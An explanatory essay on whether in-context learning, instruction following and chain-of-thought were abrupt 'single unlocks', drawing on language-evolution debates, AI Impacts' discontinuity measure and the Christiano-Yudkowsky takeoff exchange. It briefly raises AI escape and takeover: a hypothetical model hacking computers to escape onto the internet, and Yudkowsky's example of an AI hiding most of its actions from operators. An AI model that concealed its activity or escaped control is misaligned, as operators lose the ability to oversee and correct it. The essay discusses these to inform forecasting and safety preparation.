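# Were in-context learning, instruction following and chain-of-thought single unlocks in language model history?

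## What a single unlock would be, and the three cases

A language model is a computer program that estimates what text comes next in a passage. Between 2020 and 2024, these programs seemed to gain three abilities, each rather suddenly. They could pick up a task from a few examples, follow plain instructions, and reason much better by writing out intermediate steps. Some researchers think each ability was a *single unlock*, meaning one small change that opened a wide range of abilities at once, much as (on one theory) a small change in the brain gave humans language. Others think the abilities grew smoothly as models got bigger and were trained on more data. Still others think the models already had the abilities and later methods only brought them out.

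### Training and prompting

Developers build a language model in stages, and most of its abilities come from the first, pre-training. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which they set at random. They then feed it text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher one. Error is measured by the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right token, averaged over the text. If the network always gives the right token a probability of one in four, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39; if the probability is one in two, the loss is about 0.69. Developers don't program in facts or grammar. CSET, a policy research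 centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer on emergence that they design only the network's structure and its training algorithm, and find out afterwards what the network can do.

This stage produces a base model. A user gives it a text, called the prompt. The model produces a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Its parameters stay fixed while it answers, so it has to pick up anything new from the text alone. Its output also becomes part of its input, so it can use a step it has written down when it produces the next one.

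### The three abilities

In-context learning means that a model improves at a task by using material in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. A capable model given "cold: hot, tall: short, early:" continues with "late", although the prompt contains no instruction to give opposites. Researchers call a prompt with a few worked examples "few-shot" and a prompt with only a description of the task "zero-shot".

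Instruction following is harder to recognise as an achievement because people expect it of computers, but a base model only continues text. Given "Explain the tides to a child", it may well continue with "Explain earthquakes to a child" instead of explaining the tides, because such sentences often appear in lists on the web. Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions through instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses. Many add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards outputs that people prefer.

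A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Suppose Ana buys four packs of six pens and gives away seven. How many pens does she have left? A model that answers at once must produce "17" without writing any working. With a chain of thought, it first writes that 4 × 6 = 24, then that 24 − 7 = 17. A reasoning model is one trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought.

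OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and could attempt some tasks zero-shot, but it did most of them badly. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, followed in May 2020 and made few-shot prompting famous. In autumn 2021 Google published FLAN, a model tuned on instructions, and in January 2022 OpenAI presented InstructGPT, which added human feedback. Also that January, researchers at Google described chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt include the reasoning steps. By May another group had found that the words "Let's think step by step" had much the same effect without examples. ChatGPT brought instruction following to the general public in November 2022, and in September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model. These are publication dates, and whether each ability began at its date is part of the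 dispute.

### The comparison with human language

Robert Berwick, a computer scientist, and the linguist Noam Chomsky hold that the core of human language is one operation, Merge, which takes two items and forms a set from them. From *the* and *apples* it makes {the, apples}; from *ate* and that set it makes {ate, {the, apples}}. Since Merge can work on its own output, there is no longest sentence. In their book *Why Only Us* (2016) they attribute Merge to a minor mutation, and Chomsky told MIT News that there was "probably a very small change which had large effects". They argue that the change was sudden partly because no series of small steps leads from a finite stock of expressions to an infinite one. They also cite archaeological evidence. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (2014), which they wrote with Bolhuis and Tattersall, dates the anatomically modern human body to around 200,000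 years ago and the earliest undisputed symbolic objects, such as pierced shell beads, to only about 100,000. From this the four infer "a single, rapid, emergent event", though they admit that such evidence is indirect.

The psychologists Pinker and Bloom (1990) had already offered an answer to the logical half. They allowed that a single grammatical rule may be all-or-nothing, but a grammar has many rules. A mutation could take a parent with *n* rules to a child with *n* + 1, and natural selection could build up a full grammar this way, provided that each grammar along the way was useful to its owner. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, apply the objection to Merge itself. They argue that an operation's simplicity on paper is no guide to how many changes a brain needed to perform it. Half-bipedalism is also hard to imagine, but that is a poor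 reason to attribute upright walking to one mutation. Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, accept the general principle and agree that many steps came before Merge, denying only that Merge itself breaks into smaller steps.

*Why Only Us* treats the short time available as a reason to prefer one mutation to many. De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, checked that reasoning with the standard tools of population genetics. They accepted the book's assumptions and split the probability of its account into two factors: the chance that a mutation of a given benefit occurs at all, and the chance that it then spreads to everyone. If carriers leave 1 + *s* times as many offspring as other people, in a population of many thousands, the paper's formula gives one new mutant's gene a chance of roughly 1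 − e^(−2*s*/(2 + *s*)) of taking over. That is about 49% for a mutation that doubles the number of offspring (*s* = 1), and about 1% for one that increases it by a hundredth. A mutation with a huge benefit is therefore far more likely to spread once it exists, but such mutations are so rare that the most likely history is a medium number of mutations with medium effects.

The most recent large review, *What enables human language?* (Arnon, Carmel and colleagues, 2025), treats language as a convergence of several capacities with separate histories. One is learning new sounds by listening, which some birds, bats and whales can do but other primates do poorly. The review calls single-factor explanations untenable and finds it more plausible that language evolved over hundreds of thousands of years, perhaps millions, than in a recent leap. It leaves open the possibility that language as people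 now know it came together late.

The evidence is fairly strong against the idea that a single mutation produced language. It is weaker against the idea that some last step, whatever its genetic basis, had effects far larger than the step itself, and the two sides disagree about that less than they seem to. Much depends on the starting point, since language is a long accumulation if one starts from the first animal that learned a call by ear, but a leap if one starts from the moment before Merge. The same ambiguity applies to "Let's think step by step", five words that changed what a model could do, but only after pre-training on an enormous body of text.

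### Four tests

Whether or not it is true, the Berwick and Chomsky account gives a clear picture of what a single unlock would look like. It suggests four questions about each case: was the gain sudden, did it have one cause, was it general, and was it unpredicted?

None of these implies the others. An ability can arrive suddenly but be narrow. CSET's stock example is three-digit addition, which language models did badly until they reached a certain scale and then, on the usual scoring, did well. An ability can also be general but predictable. Researchers found that loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters, and a model with a lower loss tends to be better at most tasks, so developers can roughly predict when this kind of broad improvement will arrive.

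The question about causes matters because a new model usually differs from the last in size, data and training method at once. If a sudden, general gain needed all of those changes together, none of them was a single unlock. To answer the question, researchers have to vary the supposed cause while holding the rest fixed, and for many famous models nobody outside the developer can run that experiment.

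Whether a gain was unforecast depends partly on the forecasters. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, has run forecasting competitions on the performance of language models. According to CSET, the forecasts that researchers made in 2021 fell far short of what models achieved by 2022, while those made in 2022 for 2023 were much more accurate, because people had learned what to expect. A missed forecast is therefore weak evidence about what goes on inside a model, but it matters a great deal to anyone who needs time to prepare. It also matters whether forecasters got a score wrong or failed to imagine the ability at all.

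### The size of a jump

The usual way to measure a jump in performance comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It defines a discontinuity as progress well above the earlier trend, and measures its size by how many years early that progress came. Suppose the best score on a test has been rising by two points a year and stands at 40. A year later, a new model scores 66. The 26-point gain equals 13 years of progress at the old rate but took only one year, so the discontinuity is 12 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is ten to a hundred years and large if it is a hundred years or more, and uses "substantial" for both.

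Some celebrated breakthroughs are small by this measure. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive. But AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the deep learning boom, was a jump of less than ten years in the error rate of the contest's entrants, though there were only two earlier years to draw a trend from. AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found a substantial discontinuity in 20 of them, but only ten events produced a large one that clearly broke with the past. Even that should overstate how common such events are, because the group picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

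This measure is only as reliable as the trend one projects from past data. The tonnage of Royal Navy warships shows eleven moderate discontinuities between 1637 and 1876 if one projects past growth as linear or exponential, but none if one projects it as hyperbolic. Most tests for language models also stop at 100%, which limits the size of any jump. If scores had been rising by two points a year, the whole scale would cover 50 years of progress, so no model could make a large jump on it. At 20 points a year, which is closer to the pace on many recent tests, the scale would cover five years, so even a moderate jump would be impossible. The ten-year threshold makes sense for language models only on a scale with no upper limit.

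The measure also doesn't cover an ability that starts from nothing, since any progress from a flat zero counts as infinitely many years' worth. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI means artificial general intelligence) sets such cases aside, on the grounds that any important new ability should also show up as a jump in some broader measure people were already tracking. For few-shot learning, that measure would be how well the best system of any kind did the same tasks.

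### Sudden in what?

People who call these abilities sudden often mean different things. Some mean that an ability appears suddenly as models get larger. Researchers train a family of models that differ mainly in scale, plot the score against size, and see it stay flat and then rise sharply. Since a much-cited 2022 paper, "emergent ability" has meant one that smaller models lack and larger ones have. Others mean that an ability appears suddenly during a single model's training. They test copies saved during training and look for a phase change, an abrupt change in what the network does over a short stretch of steps. Most users and policymakers mean that no available system could do this last year, but one can now.

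A gain can be sudden in one of these senses and gradual in the others. OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in fifteen months and multiplied the parameters by more than a hundred, so an ability that grew fairly smoothly with size would still have looked like a leap to anyone who had tried only those two models. A phase change can begin and end in the middle of a training run, long before the public sees the model. Chain-of-thought prompting produced a sudden gain in calendar time from existing models, with no change in size or training. AI Impacts' measure covers only calendar time, so a steep rise with model size or during training is not evidence of a discontinuity by that measure until someone connects it to dates.

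### Why it matters for takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from weak to very powerful AI, and people have disputed its speed for years. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the views of two writers on AI risk. Paul Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, though he gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a much more abrupt takeoff and often cites the short evolutionary step from chimpanzees to humans.

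Different preparations make sense in each case. In a slow takeoff, people can test systems somewhat weaker than the dangerous ones and governments have time to act, but many companies and states shape the outcome and no one controls it. In a fast takeoff, people get little warning and need safety methods ready beforehand, and whoever has the first powerful system may control what follows. AI Impacts similarly links a discontinuity to the chance that one party gains a decisive advantage.

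The three abilities are some of the few candidates for an abrupt gain that researchers can examine in working systems. If a small change can open a wide range of abilities in an existing model, tests made before anyone finds that change will understate what the model can do. CSET gives chain-of-thought prompting as an example. If the abilities instead grew smoothly with scale, a trend line gives some notice, though how much is debatable. Yudkowsky objects that progress often looks smooth only in hindsight, once people know what to measure. One example in the essay is an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 earns a paper in a minor journal, and the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society.

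## The view that these abilities were smooth products of scale and data

Gradualists think language models improved at a rate that could be followed on a graph, because developers kept adding computing power, data and parameters. Few of them deny that GPT-3 was impressive, but they don't think it came much earlier than the trend predicted, and they don't expect future models to do so either.

### Worse versions come first

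The general argument is older than GPT-3. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to figure out how to make than the thing itself, so somebody will usually make the worse version first. Its second premise is that a slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would change the world nearly as much, with almost as much economic growth and military power. If both premises are true, the effects of AI build up over years. The argument needs the second premise because an early version that nobody can use would not affect the world.

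Even a "slow" takeoff would be much faster than current growth. World output now grows a little under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. The four-year doubling that Christiano expects to see first would mean growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling would mean 100%. He points out that AI would have a larger effect on the world sooner in a slow takeoff, because weaker systems would already be transforming the economy before the strongest ones exist. He guessed that AI able to produce 50% growth would precede AI able to produce 100% growth by years rather than months or decades.

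Christiano thinks the worse version should be worth a lot because developers are trying to make useful products, and if a trivial change made a product ten times better, somebody would already have made that change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a company that designs brilliant products for years but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. That could happen only if the company's managers had been oddly uninterested in profit. Christiano makes the same point about the evolution of humans from apes, which he thinks was abrupt because natural selection had not been optimizing for technology or science.

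Passages quoted in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online debate about the essay, show Christiano accepting that features of a technology change rapidly all the time when nobody is optimising them. His argument is strong for abilities that developers were already working hard to improve, but it applies much less to an ability that nobody had thought to look for.

In a short companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano answers several arguments for expecting a jump in much the same way. If people expect a jump because an AI will improve itself, he replies that a worse AI will already have been improving itself more slowly. If they expect one from scaling up a trained model, he replies that someone will have trained a less capable model before that. When they claim that AI depends on a secret ingredient, or that understanding is inherently all-or-nothing,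 he mostly asks why anyone should believe it.

Some people expect AI to improve radically once it crosses a threshold of universality, roughly the point at which a system can learn to do anything. Christiano doesn't deny that such a threshold exists, but he thinks AI will cross it long before it transforms the world. A gradualist could therefore agree that models crossed a real threshold in 2020, as long as crossing it did not immediately make them enormously more valuable.

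Christiano names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule. He says he would be largely persuaded of a fast takeoff if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as those for expecting a jump from nuclear weapons, but he had not found any that were.

### One or two years ahead of trend

In late 2021, in the forum discussion around that debate, a commenter who shared Christiano's outlook tried to quantify GPT-3's advance. The commenter plotted language models' progress over time on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of mostly newspaper text, using a measure called perplexity.

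Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which makes the loss easier to picture. A loss of ln 4 gives a perplexity of 4, meaning the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. Lower is better. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6, while GPT-3 had 3.0 zero-shot and 1.92 few-shot. The typical probability of the right word therefore rose from about 12% to 33%, and then to 52%.

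The size of a jump on such a chart is again the number of years by which a result beats the earlier trend. Suppose the best perplexity starts at 50 and falls by a fifth each year, to 40, then 32, then 25.6. If a model scores 25.6 after only one year, it is two years ahead of the trend. The commenter read the real chart as showing that GPT-3 was a discontinuity, but that ordinary progress would have reached the same point in "about one or two more years". The commenter said other tasks showed basically the same pattern.

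This falls well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but perplexity leaves little room for a jump that large. It can never fall below 1, and on real text it can't get that low, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will say next. In the invented example, ten years of progress would lower it to about 5, which may be lower than ordinary prose allows. The estimate of one or two years is more informative than the label, but it rests on one person's chart in a forum comment, and choosing different earlier results could shift the trend line.

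The commenter attributed the jump to money and suggested that OpenAI may have seen a chance to put a great deal of computing power into a language model before anyone else did. The difference in model size fits this explanation. The largest earlier model, which Microsoft had announced in February 2020, had 17 billion parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion.

Another participant, in a separate exchange, argued that jumps of this kind should count differently from technological ones. If a developer follows a known scaling law and simply spends more, any jump in results comes from a jump in spending, which can be forecast. The same person gave the extreme example of a secret government project that had run for five years and finished tomorrow at a cost of $1 trillion, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. The project would have cost ten thousand times as much, but at the rate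 the biggest training runs had been growing, it would be slightly under four years ahead.

On this account, the main cause of GPT-3 was a large increase in scale, which OpenAI bought early and anyone else could have bought later. In the Merge story, by contrast, a minor change has huge effects.

The commenter first attributed GPT-3's fame to good marketing, but withdrew the word when others objected that OpenAI had done almost none. A third participant offered a better gradualist explanation: people were legitimately surprised by how capable large models turned out to be, because pessimists had predicted on weak grounds that the trend would break, and it held. The same participant thought the trend would eventually slow if developers kept to the same kind of data, but for the boring and predictable reason that some of the uncertainty in text is irreducible, so a model has less left to gain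 as it approaches that limit.

A jump of one or two years is clearly small by the standards of ships and explosives. But Christiano guesses that only some years will separate AI that produces 50% growth from AI that produces 100%, and a two-year jump during that period could cover a good part of it. So a gradualist can be right about the size of the GPT-3 jump and still have reason to worry about the next one.

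### From perplexity to results people care about

Critics of the gradualist view object that a model's perplexity score doesn't show which abilities it has, and much of their case depends on this objection. Gradualists test the objection by comparing perplexity with measures that people care about.

The commenter's main example was a Google chatbot. Google's researchers had people judge whether each of the chatbot's replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "I don't know" often makes sense, but it is rarely specific. The researchers averaged the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific to get the Sensibleness and Specificity Average. When they plotted this score against perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, the points lay close to a straight line, so people's ratings of the chatbot improved steadily as it got better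 at predicting text. The commenter challenged the other side to pick a similar measure, easy to score and meaningful to ordinary people, and predict a jump in it.

This is real evidence, but it covers a narrow range. A near-straight line for chatbot replies doesn't establish one for translation or arithmetic. The commenter granted that arithmetic might be an exception, but expected such exceptions to be much rarer than smooth cases. More importantly, when asked whether anyone in 2018 had predicted that few-shot learning would appear in models of about GPT-3's size, the commenter said no, and called that a far more specific question than whether models would reach GPT-3's measured performance. So even this defender of the trend lines claimed only that people could have forecast the score.

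Christiano went further and said he was happy to use gradualist methods to forecast benchmarks, the jobs AI would do and the money people would pay for it. He challenged Yudkowsky to bet on almost anything. For example, he guessed that machine translation was then worth something like $100 million a year and that this would grow each year by a factor closer to two than to ten. A thousandfold increase takes ten years if the value doubles every year, but only three if it grows tenfold. He also expected almost all AI profits to come from areas that had been nearly as profitable a few years earlier.

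Christiano's forecasts allow for new products, since every product goes from no revenue to some revenue. He said it wouldn't much surprise him if people spent $1 billion a year on a technology for a while and it then went from nothing to $1 billion a year in profit. But he ruled out as crazy the idea of somebody spending $1 billion and then taking in $100 billion a year.

One of Christiano's benchmark forecasts has since gone badly. In late 2021 he put the chance that an AI would achieve a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025 at under 4%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a gold-medal score on that year's problems. If we take the forecasts as 4% and 16%, this result should shift the odds between the two forecasters by a factor of four in Yudkowsky's favour, which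 is noticeable but not decisive. Christiano had also warned that this was a poor area for extrapolation, since automated theorem-proving had attracted little investment and had only a short record. The warning is fair, but it limits his method, because a new ability has a short record almost by definition.

Which graph to extend depends partly on how one expects AI to matter. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an analysis of what GPT-3's benchmark results imply for larger models, considers separately whether a scaled-up GPT-3 would be more intelligent than people across a vast range of domains and whether it could do economically useful work. The first question is more relevant if one expects a single general system to transform society, and the second if one expects AI to automate one task at a time. Christiano's revenue forecasts address the second question, so they would miss a single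 unlock that made a model much more general some time before anyone found a way to sell it.

### What gradualists should expect to find

If in-context learning grew smoothly, models between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in size should benefit from examples in the prompt more than GPT-2 does and less than GPT-3 does, and the benefit should rise fairly steadily with scale. The best few-shot scores of 2020 should also be only a year or two ahead of other systems' scores on the same tasks. A gradualist would find it hard to explain scores that stayed flat up to some size and then rose sharply, if this happened on many tasks and under any reasonable scoring method.

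If instruction following developed gradually, base models should have obeyed some instructions, some of the time, well before FLAN and InstructGPT. The benefit of tuning should also depend on the size of the model and how many instructions it learned from. ChatGPT's sudden popularity is not much of a problem for this view, because the number of people using a product can jump on the day of its release even when its model is only a little better than the last one.

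Chain of thought is the hardest of the three for this view to explain. Prompting worked on existing models, so the gain can't be attributed to someone paying for more scale early. A gradualist could look for earlier, clumsier attempts to make models write out their working, and for a benefit that increases with model size. Otherwise the best defence is Christiano's own exception, that hardly anyone had been trying to improve how models reason in a prompt, so an easy gain remained. Later evidence can test this defence, because if it is right, companies should have used up the easy gains once they were spending heavily on reasoning, and tricks that cost almost nothing should have helped less and less.

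For reasoning models and their successors, the gradualist account is best tested with a broad measure of capability that combines many tests. Christiano expects progress to accelerate as AI becomes more useful, so a gradually steepening trend is consistent with his view. But if o1-preview or a later model scored several years ahead of its predecessors' trend on such a measure, without a matching leap in spending, the gradualist account would have failed in the case where gradualists had the most data to work with.

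## The view that smooth curves hid real thresholds

Opponents of the gradualist view mostly agree that language models' loss fell steadily and that GPT-3 landed near the trend line. But they deny that anyone could have used that line to predict what GPT-3 would be able to do, and some also argue that the model had crossed a real threshold.

### Why GPT-3 seemed different in kind

The pseudonymous independent writer Gwern Branwen made this case early. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from the months after GPT-3's release, he argues that GPT-2 had learned particular tasks, such as summarising a text, while GPT-3 had learned how to pick up new tasks from instructions or a few examples. He calls this meta-learning, or learning to learn. OpenAI had not designed GPT-3 for this. The model used a two-year-old architecture and was trained only to predict the next token of web text.

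Gwern was surprised that scaling still worked, because several earlier large models had made him suspect that the gains were shrinking. But the loss kept falling at the predicted rate. He found it odd that so little of the change showed up in standard test scores. He wrote that nobody who read GPT-3's results on Penn Treebank or LAMBADA would have expected its jokes or its mostly working JavaScript tutorials. The few-shot results might have been a clue, but only to readers who already thought meta-learning was important.

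Loss can hide a change like this because it is an average over all the text. In Gwern's example, a model has to choose between "he" and "she" in a sentence about a woman called Janelle eating ice cream. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once, but a model that always gets such pronouns right would beat one that guesses at random by less than 0.02 bits per character (bits are the unit of loss when the logarithms are to base 2). A model that has learned nothing scores 8 bits per character, and learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5. That lowers the loss at least 150 times as much as getting the pronouns right does, though the output is still gibberish. Gwern concludes that the last small reductions in loss require the most intelligence.

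He seems to overstate how far the loss fell between the two models. He says it roughly halved, from about 3.3 for GPT-2 to 1.73 for GPT-3, but he calculated the first figure with base-2 logarithms, while the formula behind the second uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was closer to a quarter. This correction helps his argument, because if he is right about the gain in ability, it came with an even smaller change in loss than he thought.

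Gwern also suggests why an ability might appear abruptly, using addition as an example. There are 10,000 ways to pair two numbers below 100, and a million ways to pair two numbers below 1,000. He guesses that a network could memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of adding would take up. While the training text contains few sums, memorising them is the easier way to predict the next token. Once the text contains far more sums than the network can store, the general method takes less space than memorising them, and there may be a phase change as the network switches to it. The same could happen with learning itself. A network trained on enough slightly different tasks may do better with a general procedure for working out what the task is than with a separate trick for each.

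This is a hypothesis about the network's internals, and Gwern offered no measurements of them. Other researchers have since looked for abrupt changes of this kind during training. Gwern also wasn't sure whether GPT-2 had been too small or hadn't trained for long enough on enough text. Even if he is right, few-shot learning was not a single unlock, because producing it still took a large increase in scale.

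### Curves made of other curves

Gwern returned to the subject in late 2021, in the comments under the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky, in response to the estimate, based on Penn Treebank, that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of trend. He wrote that progress is a stack of S-shaped curves. Each method improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, so the overall trend continues only if somebody finds the next method in time. Go programs had long relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by simulating many games that could follow it. By Gwern's account, that approach had stalled well below the best human players before DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks. There was no guarantee that anyone would find the new method, even though one can draw a line through the old programs and AlphaGo and call the result predictable.

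Another commenter objected that if successive methods are independent discoveries, a stronger one should sometimes arrive before a weaker one, causing a jump in the trend. A record with few jumps suggests that something else determines the rate of progress. The commenter guessed that outside factors, such as available computing power, limit how fast a new method can improve.

Gwern also used S-curves to describe the many abilities inside one family of models. He believes that the loss curve looks smooth because hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs average out. Suppose a test covers 1,000 skills, each absent in models below a size that varies by skill and complete in models above it. If ten skills switch on with every step up in size, the average score rises by one percentage point per step. The graph is a straight line, although no skill improved gradually. A thousand gradual improvements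 could produce the same line, so a smooth average is poor evidence of whether the individual skills improved gradually or abruptly.

To show how little one can learn from the line, Gwern imagined asking the forecaster who drew it at what loss a model could hack into computers and escape onto the internet, whether few-shot learning would start at 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 billion parameters, and what would come next now that models could write programs. The forecaster could say only how low the loss would go and how much computer time that would take. Gwern wrote that nothing about a score of 0.80 bits per character makes it obvious that such a model is useful while one at 0.90 is largely useless. He thought that even OpenAI's staff, who believed in scaling, could not have said in 2015 that interesting behaviour would begin at around a billion parameters.

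One of Gwern's questions is weaker than the others. He asked when models would solve Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and had the forecaster fail to answer. But in his own essay he had used graphs of GPT-3's scores on a large set of such puzzles, rather than its perplexity, to estimate that models would solve the set by about 10 trillion parameters. Extrapolation can therefore help predict an ability once people have a test for it and have tried the test on models of several sizes. Gwern's argument is strongest for abilities that nobody is measuring yet, and in 2018 few-shot learning was close to being one.

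### Yudkowsky's milestones

Yudkowsky took up Gwern's questions in the same thread. People want to know when humans will land on the Moon, he wrote, and they can't work that out from a smooth trend in brain size over the last million years. AI researchers had forecast some trends well. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had correctly predicted how much computing power $10 million would buy in about 2010. But nobody could use his prediction to work out when a machine would match a person, because nobody knew how much computing power that required. Yudkowsky said that if people had watched AI develop on several other planets, they could mark the milestones on the trend line, but they have seen it only once and it isn't finished.

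In his running commentary on Christiano's essay, which Yudkowsky and Christiano reproduce, Yudkowsky grants that some step in any process is continuous. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile of uranium and graphite that almost did. Almost was not enough, because the number of neutrons compounds with each generation. If each generation is 0.99 times as large as the one before, fewer than one in 20,000 neutrons are left after 1,000 generations. If each is 1.01 times as large, there are about 21,000 times as many as at the start. A smooth 2% change in the multiplication factor is enough to produce this difference.

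Yudkowsky therefore thinks Christiano is right that a slightly worse version comes first, but that this is often irrelevant, because the worse version may have 95% of the technology and almost none of the effect. He cites DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its second version was the first one good enough to start replacing other methods of finding those shapes. He also imagines an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It has good reason to behave, because they would catch it if it didn't. If it could hide everything, it would lose that reason, so a small improvement in concealment could completely change its behaviour.

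Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. What matters about a model is which things it can do.
2. A model can gain an important ability while its loss falls only slightly.
3. Nobody knows beforehand which ability goes with which loss.
4. Therefore, someone who can forecast the loss still can't forecast which important abilities will appear, or when.

This conclusion about forecasting seems right for 2020, but it doesn't show that anything new appeared inside GPT-3. That requires the separate claim that GPT-3 had a general procedure for learning from examples and GPT-2 did not. Either claim can be true without the other. An abrupt change can be predictable, as when water boils, and an ability that grew steadily with model size might still have surprised everyone because nobody thought to plot it. Gwern defends both claims, but his questions to the imaginary forecaster support only the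 one about forecasting.

A participant in the thread said a trend line would be useful if it were marked with the level at which a milestone occurs. For example, Go programs and human players both have ratings, so a graph of the programs' ratings with a horizontal line at the level of human professionals would let a forecaster see roughly when the programs would start to win. The milestone would still be sudden, but forecasters would expect it. Perplexity graphs had no such line to mark where few-shot learning would appear or where a model would be good enough to sell.

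### Replies at the time

Matthew Barnett, the commenter who had made the Penn Treebank estimate, replied that he found it a bit suspicious that what jumps is hard to measure while what changes smoothly is easy to measure. He said GPT-3 might only have seemed like a leap, and he wanted to see what earlier progress on the same abilities had looked like. Edouard Harris, another participant, answered that some abrupt abilities, such as arithmetic, are easy to measure.

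Barnett also argued that "nobody predicted this" counts against a theory only if its supporters had predicted something else. He knew of no gradualist who had called GPT-3's abilities impossible or very unlikely, and Gwern himself had said that GPT-3 mattered because the trend held, which is what a gradualist expects. Harris conceded that he knew of no failed predictions. But he argued that being able to predict what a model of a given size would do would be a very valuable skill, so if gradualists weren't making such predictions, it was most likely because they couldn't. He allowed that OpenAI might be an exception, since it had in effect bet a lot of money that a much larger model would be much more capable.

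Barnett's reply defends gradualists against the charge that they were wrong, but it also means they can't count few-shot learning as evidence for their theory, because the theory made no prediction about it.

Christiano responded by offering to bet on almost anything, with Yudkowsky choosing the topic. He argued that if Yudkowsky thinks some measure is always smooth but nobody can tell which one in advance, then Yudkowsky should think smooth progress on any particular measure is less likely than a gradualist does. This disagreement is about the near future and could be settled fairly quickly. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of five surprising events a 20% chance and Christiano gives each 5%. If none happens, the odds shift towards Christiano by a factor of (0.95/0.80)⁵, or about 2.4. If exactly one happens, they shift towards Yudkowsky by a factor of about 2.

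Yudkowsky expected trends to continue or break in ways he couldn't foresee, and he said that he and Christiano would probably both predict the next few years by extending straight lines. He asked Christiano to publish his own forecasts and take the credit if they came true. Gwern similarly challenged Barnett to describe what the best models would be able to do in November 2023. Christiano was willing to give odds on specific abilities if someone else named them. Each side wanted the other to go first because it is much easier to put a probability on an ability than to think of the ability.

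### What would change their minds

The two men did find one disagreement, about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano first put the chance at under 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. His 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* also gives a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance of a gold medal at 16%, so the gold medals of 2025 favour him by a factor of two rather than four.

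The IMO gold medals are not much evidence of a leap in ability. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems that the Google and OpenAI models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth, which neither solved, was much harder than any problem an AI system had solved before. Five happened to be just enough for gold, so the milestone came when it did because that year's problems suited the models. This fits Yudkowsky's description of milestones and Christiano's description of progress equally well.

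Forecasters had still been badly wrong about mathematics. In the announcement quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), one of the OpenAI researchers behind the result recalled predicting in 2021 that models would score 30% by July 2025 on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. He had thought everyone else was too optimistic. Another OpenAI researcher said the medal surprised many people even inside the company, but he also listed the easier tests that models had mastered in turn beforehand (quoted in Willison, 2025). Forecasters had misjudged how fast models would improve on existing tests. The threshold view is a stronger claim, that important abilities will appear that nobody has anticipated, and forecasts about a named contest cannot test it.

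Its defenders said what would count against them. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, called the predictability of progress a crux and said that he and Yudkowsky would change their views substantially if somebody forecast machine learning extremely well for several years. Gwern said he would accept a smooth curve as the baseline if it measured the capability that matters, which he described half-jokingly as a rating for taking over the world. These are fair tests of the claim about forecasting, but Yudkowsky's version is harder to refute because he allows that the decisive technology might show no large jump on existing tasks and then spread quickly to tasks that few people were watching.

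Christiano said he would take Yudkowsky's view more seriously if Yudkowsky's forecasts turned out about as good as his own wherever they disagreed. An Olympiad gold as early as 2024 would also have greatly surprised him, since he gave it about a 1% chance. The claim about mechanism needs different evidence. If the benefit of examples in the prompt rose steadily with model size, as gradualists expect, Gwern was wrong to say that GPT-3 differed in kind, no matter how few people predicted it.

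## The view that later methods released what the base model already had

Gradualists and their opponents mostly argue about how a model gains an ability. A third view is that the model often had the ability well before anyone saw it. Pre-training builds ability fairly smoothly, and somebody later finds a way to make it usable with little extra work. Users then see a jump in what models do, although the models' underlying abilities have hardly changed.

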